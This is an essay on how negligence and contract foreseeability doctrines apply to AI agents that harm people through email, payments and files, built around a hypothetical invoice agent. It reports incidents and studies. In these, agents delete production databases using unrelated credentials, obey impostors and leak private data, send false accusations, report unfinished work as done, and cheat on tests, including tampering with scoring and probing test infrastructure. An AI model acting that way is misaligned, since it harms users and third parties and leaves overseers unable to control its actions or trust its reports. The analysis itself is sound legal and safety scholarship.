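# Foreseeability and liability when AI agents cause harm through email, payments and files

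## Agents, tools and what the law means by foreseeable

In the United States and England, a person whose carelessness causes harm is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. Contract law has a comparable limit on the losses that follow a broken promise. Judges developed these limits in disputes about railways, ships and mills, and now have to apply them to AI agents, which send email, spend money and change files on somebody's behalf, and sometimes do things nobody intended or specifically expected. The company that built the agent may then truthfully reply that it had no idea the agent would do that. Few such disputes have reached a court, so lawyers still have to argue largely from older cases about how much that reply helps the company.

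### How an agent works

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is an outside system that the agent can operate, such as a mailbox, a payment account or a file store. The agent is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The model receives the goal in ordinary words, along with a description of each tool, and outputs a request to use one of them, for example to search the mailbox for unpaid invoices. Conventional software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next request. This continues until the model produces a closing message instead of a request, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. No programmer writes the sequence of steps beforehand. The same goal can lead to different steps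 on different days, because the mailbox has changed or because the model's output varies from run to run.

When applied to AI agents, words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply intention or awareness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, includes the same caution. An AI agent is also not an "agent" in the older legal sense of a person who agrees to act for somebody else and under that person's control.

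"Agent" has no settled technical definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Staufer and colleagues include a product in their index only if it can work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a broadly stated goal, handle vague instructions across a range of tasks, and write to a computer as well as read from it.

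Write access is the requirement that matters most for liability. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots. A chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, as Staufer and colleagues note, whereas an agent can do harm directly. An agent's developer therefore often cannot point to an intervening human decision, as a chatbot's developer can.

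Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems into five levels according to how much the model controls:

- Level 0, simple processor: the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- Level 1, router: the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote.
- Level 2, tool call: the model picks a tool and the inputs to it.
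- Level 3, multi-step agent: the model determines which functions to run, when, and whether to carry on, while people still determine which functions exist.
- Level 4, fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

The level numbers come from Abungu (2026), *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of American negligence law that concentrates on levels 3 and 4. Those are also the levels that matter here, because at both a person sets the goal and the system works out the steps. The line between them is less clear than the list suggests. Abungu knew of no publicly released level 4 agent and put Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at level 3, even though it routinely writes and runs code. Mitchell and colleagues add elsewhere that a fully autonomous system writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints", which may explain the classification. But an agent with a command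 line and a loosely worded task can come close to doing that during an ordinary job.

People also set the level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A developer can build the same model into a product that asks before every payment or into one that never asks. Users can then change the level further. Claude Code requires approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026,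 cover one company's models and rely on Claude's own classification of the calls.

### The invoice example

A small firm gives an agent access to its mailbox, company card and shared drive, and asks it to pay the firm's overdue invoices. The agent pays one supplier's $40,000 invoice twice. It deletes a client's records to free space on the drive. It falsely tells a business partner's customers by email that the partner is insolvent. Nobody at the firm or at the company that built the agent intended or specifically expected the duplicate payment, the deletion or the false email.

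Four parties matter. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product. The deployer, here the firm, is the business that puts the agent to work and gives it access to tools. The user is whoever typed the instruction, probably an employee. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the developer or the deployer. In this example, the client and the partner may well have contracts with the firm, but they are still third parties in a claim against the developer.

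| What the agent did | Who suffers the harm | Contract with the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $40,000 twice | The firm, at least until the supplier returns the money | Yes |
| Deleted the client's records | The client, and the firm if it has to restore them or pay compensation | Client no, firm yes |
| Announced the partner's insolvency | The partner, and perhaps customers who cancel orders because of the email | No |

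The table assumes that the firm bought the agent directly from the developer, but often it will not have. Nearly all the products Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on one of three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a firm may have a contract with the company that sells the product but not with the company whose model the product uses.

The example involves losses of money, data and reputation, but no bodily injury. Some of these losses are pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. This affects how far the existing authorities apply, because Abungu's proposals concern only personal injury and the leading American restatement of negligence principles covers physical harm.

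### Two kinds of claim, four tests

The firm can sue on its contract. Parties take on contractual obligations voluntarily and can also agree to limit them. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a model developer that excludes liability for a customer's particular use and makes the customer responsible for testing and oversight. Such a term may defeat the firm's claim over the second $40,000. Its presence in the firm's contract does not by itself bar a claim by the client or the partner, who never agreed to it.

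Their claim against the developer is mainly in negligence, which applies whether or not the parties have dealt with each other. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind for which it is legally liable.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written by a group of English barristers and legal experts, set out how these rules apply to AI. It does not bind any court, but judges and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements. Summaries of the new statement differ slightly on how likely developers and deployers are to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* says they are likely to be liable unless the harm was unforeseeable. Slaughter and May's *New statement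 on liability for AI harms* says they "could be liable", with the same exception.

Foreseeability comes in at four points, three of them in negligence and the last in contract:

- Duty of care: would a reasonable developer have foreseen that carelessness might harm people in the claimant's position?
- Breach: given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, did the developer take the precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken?
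- Scope of liability, or proximate cause: is the harm that happened one of the risks that made the developer's conduct careless?
- Remoteness of loss in contract: when the parties made the contract, could they reasonably have contemplated this kind of loss as a result of a breach?

The tests for breach and scope of liability can give different answers on the same facts. Abungu borrows an illustration from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, because breach depends on all the dangers each posed to other people. For scope of liability, the court looks at the particular injury to the particular claimant. So a developer might be in breach for releasing an agent with no spending limit, and still argue that a false email about insolvency is unrelated to the risk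 that a spending limit guards against.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow but are not bound by, gives a standard wording of these tests. *Figuring Foreseeability* (Owen, 2009) examines its final draft, which defines negligence in terms of the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm. The draft's rule on scope of liability refers instead to harm that results "from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Owen argues that this means much the same, since only foreseeable risks can make conduct negligent. The drafters wanted to remove foreseeability from the duty test entirely, but Abungu reports that most state courts have kept it there. In the United States, a judge decides duty, while a jury normally decides negligence and scope of liability, so a ruling at the duty stage that harm was unforeseeable can end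 a case before a jury hears it.

### Why foreseeability limits liability

A harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant did not foresee it. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 that Owen discusses, a man built a hayrick close to his neighbour's cottages, the rick caught fire and the cottages burned down. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence, so it was no defence that he had honestly used his best judgment. Courts treat defendants as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, and a reasonable person sometimes has to investigate. Even if a developer was sincerely surprised by the deleted records, the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have found out before releasing the agent.

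Owen argues that limiting liability to foreseeable harm is fair. Blame presupposes a choice, and people can choose badly only with regard to consequences they were able to consider. The consequences of any act continue indefinitely, so liability for all of them would have little to do with what anyone did wrong. Abungu adds the more practical reason that nobody can take precautions against a risk they could not have known about.

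Not everyone accepts that liability should depend on foresight. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré held that people are responsible for the outcomes of what they do, foreseeable or not, because those outcomes are part of who they are. But he conceded that this responsibility alone creates no duty to pay compensation, and that an apology is often enough. *Foreseeability Conventions* describes other critics, who consider the test empty because a court can characterise almost any consequence as either foreseeable or unforeseeable. Owen accepts much of this criticism but keeps the test, arguing that wrongdoing makes no sense without it.

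Owen considers and rejects the argument that even the unexpected could be called foreseeable, since everybody knows that unexpected things happen. Owen replies that accepting this in effect replaces fault with strict liability, which makes people pay for harm however careful they were. That reply is convincing for a driver or a man with a hayrick, but less so for a company that designs an AI agent to take steps nobody listed and sells it on that basis. Abungu argues that agents are opaque and unpredictable because of developers' own choices, typically to favour performance over interpretability, and that it would be inequitable to let developers use those choices as a defence.

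This answers the point about fairness well, but the point about precautions less well, because knowing that an agent will do something unlisted does not tell a developer what to guard against. A developer can still take some precautions, such as requiring approval before a large payment or keeping a copy of every deleted file, without knowing which payment or file will go wrong.

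## What agents with access to tools have done unasked

Most public reports of agents causing unplanned harm involve files and databases, probably because programmers started using agents early and tend to write about what goes wrong. Reports about email are fewer and often rely on one person's account, and reports about payments are rarer still.

### Files and credentials

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings, payments and fleets. The founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential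 that did not match.

The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an API token (a kind of password that lets software operate an outside service) that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and as far as Crane could see, the backups were deleted with it.

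Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Crane treats the deletion as a violation of that rule, as does the explanation the model generated when Crane asked for one. But read literally, the rule did not cover a command to a hosting company. According to the explanation, the model had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This is plausible, but the model generated this text afterward, and it may not describe what produced the command.

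Several companies contributed to what the agent could do. PocketOS created the token to manage web addresses and left it in a file. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data, and did not let users limit its tokens to particular operations. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also says that Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop such commands.

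The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe, a payment processor, for accounts missing from the restored database. Crane described these events before Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery came on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive contacting Crane. The loss was therefore mainly a weekend of disruption and emergency work.

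*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post by the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo, describes a similar deletion by the hosting service's built-in agent. The customer had asked it to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up an empty one and removed the disk, which held about 400 MB of backups. This is one customer's short complaint, and it is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's own agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review.

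### Email and payments

In September 2026 a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission. The user had given ChatGPT access by linking the account. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports this as an allegation, and the claim should carry little weight on its own.

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form despite an instruction not to (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). This disclosure is harder to dismiss because the company was reporting on its own agents. Agents have also contacted strangers during safety tests, including a British test in which an agent sent malicious files to real people (Human Resources Director, 2026, *AI agent sent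 malicious files to real people during safety test*).

In the payments case in Anthropic's disclosure, the agents exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying for it, so whoever charges for the data lost the fee, whereas the agent in the invoice example pays too much. Unwanted spending barely appears in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. Its published categories include destructive actions, credential misuse and unauthorised communication, but not spending. Perhaps few people have given agents a payment card, or those who have are less likely to post about it on programmers' forums.

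Agents can also cost their owners money without accessing a payment account, by using computing services their owners pay for. This happened in a laboratory study in early 2026, which is also the most detailed public record of what agents do with email.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents and had twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, 20 GB of storage that persisted between sessions, and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents also had email accounts and could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw, an open-source program, connected the models to the tools.

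Some researchers made ordinary requests and others tried to break the agents. One researcher, who was not the owner of an agent called Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered to reset its whole email setup and did so after asking for and receiving confirmation. The owner had to reinstall the email system by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

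The study describes eleven cases in detail. In several, a researcher used pressure or a false story to get a result that an innocent request might also have produced.

| Case | What happened | Did it take a hostile person? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Ash wiped its own email setup | No, only an insistent one |
| Requests from strangers | Agents ran commands and moved files for people who were not their owners; one handed over a list of 124 emails | No for most requests; the list followed invented urgency |
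| Private data | An agent that had refused to give out a Social Security number disclosed it when asked for the full email | A researcher used a false story |
| Loops | Monitoring requests left programs running with no end point; two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days | No for the programs; a researcher set up the exchange on purpose |
| Overload | About ten emails with large attachments put the email server out of action | Yes |
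| Provider limits | The model provider's service cut off answers about Hong Kong politics | No |
| Guilt | Ash deleted records and agreed to leave the chat server | Yes |
| False owner | Ash deleted its own files and handed over administrative access | Yes |
| Shared skills | Two agents worked out together how to download research papers | No, and nothing went wrong |
| Planted rules | Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down | Yes |
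| False accusation | Ash emailed its contacts an invented allegation about a named person | Yes |

The false accusation resembles the insolvency email in the invoice example. In an experiment after the main two weeks of the study, a researcher posing as Ash's owner described an emergency, accused someone of planning violence and told Ash to spread the word. Within minutes, other researchers were asking about the message. In the invoice example, however, nobody tricks the agent into sending the email. The closest the study comes to an unprompted email of that kind is a milder case, in which Ash published a document about its first week that named six researchers without their consent, before anyone had put pressure on it.

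The message loop used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers usually charge for, so the bill would have been small. The monitoring programs seem more worrying for an owner. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, Ash started two programs that would run indefinitely and reported that the setup was complete.

Shapira and colleagues also describe five failed attempts to manipulate agents. Agents refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails or pass on hidden instructions to other agents. But their resistance did not always hold up in a new conversation. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel they had already used, the agent Ash recognized the impersonation because the researcher's account number had not changed. When the same researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the false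 name.

*Agents of Chaos* is good evidence that these failures are possible with ordinary tools, but it was not designed to measure how often they happen. A single convincing counterexample was enough for its method, and the researchers deliberately looked for failures in early software with almost no restrictions. The agents also mostly waited for detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to act independently. A firm that uses an agent for its invoices therefore cannot use the study to estimate how often to expect a failure.

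### How often agents misbehave in tests

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the security company Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

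Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse to save time. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This closely resembles the deletion of the client's records in the invoice example.

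How often an agent misbehaves can depend heavily on the instructions it reads before it acts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the figure fell to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under the warning, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

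Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how teammates affect whether an agent cheats. Across 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, 33% cheated in the first round, when they had no examples from teammates and had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing an agent alone could therefore badly understate how often it would cheat in a group.

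Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all five models it examined on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker), a separate report on British safety tests, describes agents taking unauthorised actions online. Testing can also harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

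These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to harm someone while paying invoices. Testers choose tasks that offer a tempting shortcut, which many office tasks lack, and a cheat that fools a scoring program may harm nobody. But a firm may give its agent broader access than the testers did, use it for months, and expose it to strangers' emails. The tests could therefore overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use, and there is no good way yet to tell which.

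The rates differ greatly between models, and even a low rate leaves some risk. If a firm's tasks carried the same 0.8% risk as Gray Swan's scenarios, and each run were independent, the chance of at least one incident in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the calculation shows how a company with thousands of customers could see incidents regularly even from a model that rarely causes them.

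Surveys of businesses come closer to ordinary use but are imprecise. Cross cites research by the security company Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure includes unconfirmed suspicions, and it gives little indication of how often agents take unauthorised actions per task.

### Why nobody can list the actions beforehand

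Suppose the invoice agent has ten operations. It can search, read, send and delete emails, make a payment, look up a transaction, and list, read, write and delete files. If it takes ten steps and can use any operation at each one, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences. In general, b options at each of n steps give bⁿ sequences.

That count doesn't include what each operation is applied to. If every operation could apply to any of 100 emails, files or payees, the agent would have 1,000 options at each step and 10³⁰ possible sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences every second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all. The larger count still excludes the possible wordings of each email, which have no practical limit.

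Nearly all these sequences are nonsense that no competent model would produce, so their number doesn't measure the danger. But the growth remains a problem even with only three realistic options at each step, since ten steps give 59,049 sequences and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The tester would also have to know which three options were realistic. For a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, probably no one would have listed searching an unrelated file for a token.

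The effect of a command can also change over time. When Cursor's agent sent its deletion command, Railway's system carried it out immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since changed this, and customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made with that command. Tests of the same agent before and after the change would therefore have measured different dangers.

Other people can change an agent's surroundings on purpose. In the planted-rules case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to save a link to a shared list of rules, then edited the list, which changed the instructions without changing the link. Even in identical surroundings, an agent's behavior may not be reliably predictable, because its history matters and the model's output varies. Two agents called Doug and Mira ran on the same model for the same owner, but when a researcher asked each of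 them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira moved it.

### Failures that recur

The number of possible sequences is much larger than the number of ways they go wrong. An agent could reach the client's records by thousands of routes and still end by deleting them. The incidents and tests fall into a few familiar kinds:

- Destroying something to get past an obstacle. Cursor's agent deleted a database over a credential problem, and Ash wiped its email setup because it could not delete one message.
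- Using access that was available but meant for something else, such as PocketOS's token for managing web addresses.
- Obeying the wrong person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often did what strangers asked, and a copied display name was sometimes enough to pass for the owner.
- Sending private or false information to outsiders, as with the Social Security number and the murder tip.
- Reporting success when the job is unfinished or has gone wrong. Ash did this with the secret email.

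User reports describe some of the same kinds of behaviour. Of the incidents collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild, 43.4% involved overeagerness, 17.2% destructive actions, 6.6% unauthorised access and 2.0% unauthorised communication, with some incidents counted in more than one category. The published reports come from programmers' forums and similar sites. A language model classified them, and nobody has verified the events. The collection has no record of how many tasks went well, so it cannot give a failure rate. The model rated 78.8% of the incidents as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as severe.

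The same kinds of failure appear in a founder's account, a laboratory study and a commercial test, so they are unlikely to be specific to one product. Gray Swan could write a scenario about clearing a shared store only because somebody had already thought an agent might delete the wrong thing.

Of the three actions in the invoice example, deleting the client's records to free space has the closest counterparts in this record, from both ordinary use and testing. The counterparts to the false insolvency email are looser, since a researcher had to trick Ash into its worst message. The duplicate payment has no close match among these cases, though an agent that wrongly records a payment as failed could plausibly pay again.

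## Whether the developer owes strangers a duty of care

The client whose records the agent deleted and the partner it described as insolvent have no contract with the developer, so each must persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty of care. If the judge finds no duty, the claim ends before it reaches a jury, which gives the developer good reason to argue at this stage that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The strength of that argument depends on where the claimant sues and, even more, on the kind of loss.

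### Foreseeability as part of the duty question

The classic American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. As Abungu recounts it, a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a distant bystander, Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because a duty extends only to people foreseeably within the zone of danger. Judge Andrews dissented. He thought people owe a general duty of care, and that foreseeability belongs to the later question of how far liability reaches, which a jury decides.

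Under Cardozo's approach, the partner would have to show that a developer could have foreseen danger to someone in the partner's position. That is fairly easy if the position covers any business the firm writes to, and much harder if the developer must have foreseen how an agent that pays bills would come to write about a partner's solvency. American courts differ on how much detail they require. According to a 2011 survey by Jonathan Cardi, on which Abungu relies, most state courts look closely at the particular claimant's injury or risk. Others ask whether the injury fits a class of risk that the defendant created, and only a handful consistently use general categories.

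California starts from a general duty of care and uses foreseeability to decide on exceptions. In the California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest injured his hand when a cracked tap handle broke in his host's bathroom. He said she had known about the crack and hadn't warned him. The court held that the state's civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and that judges should make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. It listed the main considerations: the foreseeability of harm to the claimant, the certainty of the injury, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

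California judges now assess "foreseeability of harm to the plaintiff" for whole categories of conduct, although the phrase sounds like Cardozo's question. Johnny Kesner died after contracting mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos. As a boy he had often stayed with an uncle who worked at a brake-shoe plant, and he claimed that the uncle's clothes carried the dust home. In *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that employers using asbestos owed a duty to members of their workers' households. The employer needed to foresee only the general character of the harm, not that a nephew would roughhouse with his uncle.

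The employers also argued that scientists had not yet agreed on the danger. The California Supreme Court replied that foreseeability does not require a consensus, and pointed to federal workplace rules from 1972 and a 1965 journal article about people who had fallen ill from living with an asbestos worker. A claimant suing an agent's developer could likewise cite incidents and test results published before the developer's alleged carelessness. But the court limited the duty to the worker's household, excluding other people the worker might meet.

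### The Restatement's presumption of a duty

Section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* removes foreseeability from the duty question. A person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A court may make an exception for a class of cases if it states the principle or policy that justifies the exception, but it may not do so because the harm was unforeseeable on the facts of a particular case.

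In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), a couple had taken apart a trampoline and left the pieces in their yard, about 38 feet from a road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The trial judge dismissed his claim because the couple could not have foreseen that the trampoline would end up on the road. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted a draft of section 7 and sent the case back for trial. It accepted the drafters' reasoning that small changes in the facts can greatly change how much risk is foreseeable, so a judge cannot usefully assess foreseeability for a whole category of cases. The court left that assessment to the jury, as part of deciding whether the defendant was careless.

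Steenson (2023), in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, lists Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska among the states that have adopted the approach, and Delaware, Indiana and Kansas as having expressly rejected it. Delaware's supreme court asked the parties for extra briefs on section 7, then rejected it as "too wide a leap".

Texas judges still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. After a visitor was assaulted and robbed at an apartment complex, a trial judge held a two-day hearing with opposing experts just to decide whether the complex owed the visitor a duty. Justice Don Willett of the Texas Supreme Court worried that such hearings let judges decide questions that usually go to juries. An AI developer might welcome such a hearing because its experts could explain in detail why nobody had predicted the particular email that caused the harm.

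Section 7, however, covers only physical harm, which the Restatement defines as impairment of the human body, land or tangible property. The false insolvency email impairs none of these, so the presumption does not help the partner even in Iowa.

English judges treat foreseeability as necessary but not sufficient for a duty of care. In *Heaven v Pender* (1883), which *Rowland* quotes, Brett MR tried to derive a duty from any danger to person or property that someone of ordinary sense would recognise. Modern courts are more cautious, following precedent in familiar situations, such as a manufacturer whose product injures a consumer, and extending the law to new ones step by step. Before recognising a new kind of duty, they look for foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties (proximity), and reasons to think a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

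### Abungu's case for a categorical duty

Abungu is most concerned about courts that examine the details at the duty stage. He expects developers in those courts to argue that how their design led to the injury was too novel or obscure to foresee, and he thinks they will sometimes win. He responds that developers chose to make their systems hard to predict.

Abungu takes the idea of an "abstraction choice" from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Engineers abstract when they specify a component only by its inputs, outputs and the relationship between them. For example, an engineer can describe a coffee machine as turning water and beans into coffee without considering where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers do something similar when they adopt a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and let training find whatever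 internal rules give the best results. Decision trees and rule-based systems are easier to interpret, but developers usually reject them as less accurate or harder to scale. Developers make a comparable choice about autonomy. In reinforcement learning, for example, they specify a reward and let the model learn how to earn it.

Abungu considers three replies. The first is that opacity comes from the nature of these systems, including abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow. He finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers could still define the scope of the problem more thoughtfully. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He sees this as an attempt to fix a problem they created by putting performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way. He gives this reply the least weight,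 because courts have often held that a common practice was careless.

He then sorts American courts into three groups and proposes a different change for each:

| How judges treat foreseeability in the duty test | Abungu's examples | What he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| In effect, they presume it in every case | Oregon | No change |
| They presume a duty unless policy weighs against it | Iowa, Nebraska | Deny a duty only in extraordinary cases, such as those with serious national security concerns |
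| They examine the particular facts | New York | Ask only whether the injury falls within a broad category |

The category would cover any personal injury to anyone from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. In Abungu's example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a court that examines the particular facts, the developer could argue that the error arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's proposal, the family would need to show only a personal injury from one of the three causes, without tracing the error to a particular design decision.

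The proposal also covers only claims against developers of level 3 and 4 agents, and it excludes purely economic losses. A developer could still argue at the later stages that it took reasonable care or that the specific harm was unforeseeable. Abungu uses these limits to answer objections that his rule would unsettle negligence law and discourage useful innovation. He adds that courts changed the law to deal with the new dangers of the industrial revolution and can do so again.

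The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries will produce little extra care, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu partly agrees, but replies that giving injured people access to a court is worthwhile in itself, and that the prospect of liability might still encourage general precautions, such as making models more transparent.

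### Does an opaque design make its results foreseeable?

The abstraction argument seems right as a point about fairness, but it does not show that developers could foresee the harm. Abungu himself describes the aim as shifting the risk of "unforeseeable harms" onto developers. A developer who chooses a design that nobody can inspect does not learn from that choice what the design will do. A driver who puts on a blindfold can foresee hitting somebody, but only because everyone already knows that cars are dangerous to pedestrians.

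With agents, the knowledge that makes harm foreseeable comes mostly from their tools. Anyone who lets a program delete files can foresee that it might delete the wrong one, even if the program is a twenty-line script that is easy to read. Likewise, a program that can make payments might pay the wrong amount, and one that can write emails might send something false. A court that describes harm in broad categories can therefore find it foreseeable from the agent's access alone, without deciding whether the developer was at fault for choosing a transformer.

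The argument is also stronger for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can require approval before each payment and still sell a useful agent, but it would struggle to make one that reads invoices and answers email if it had to replace the language model with a decision tree. Abungu accepts that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. If so, the developer's real choice was often whether to build the agent. Making it pay for the results of that choice, however careful it was afterwards, would be strict liability. Abungu stops short of this by keeping the later tests, so his claimants gain a chance to reach a jury, where the developer can argue again that it could not have foreseen the harm.

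### Why foreseeable financial losses may not count

Proving foreseeability may not be enough when the harm is done through email and payments, because courts generally refuse to recognise a duty in negligence to avoid causing pure economic loss, even when the loss was easy to foresee.

The California Supreme Court's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) arose from a four-month leak at an underground gas storage facility outside Los Angeles. The leak began in October 2015, and about 15,000 people temporarily moved away. Local businesses, including a martial arts centre, a day care and restaurants, sued the gas company for income lost when their customers left. None of the named businesses alleged personal injury or property damage. The court unanimously rejected their claims, though it accepted that such losses were real and foreseeable.

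The California Supreme Court's main concern was where liability would stop. The businesses wanted to sue on behalf of everyone doing business within five miles of the gas leak. The court saw no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, or to exclude suppliers and employees who lived farther off. Physical damage tends to be limited, whereas financial losses spread from one business to the next. The court also thought that businesses could insure their own income more easily than a gas company could insure against everyone's losses. It called its rule the "least-worst" available and admitted that the result could be unfair.

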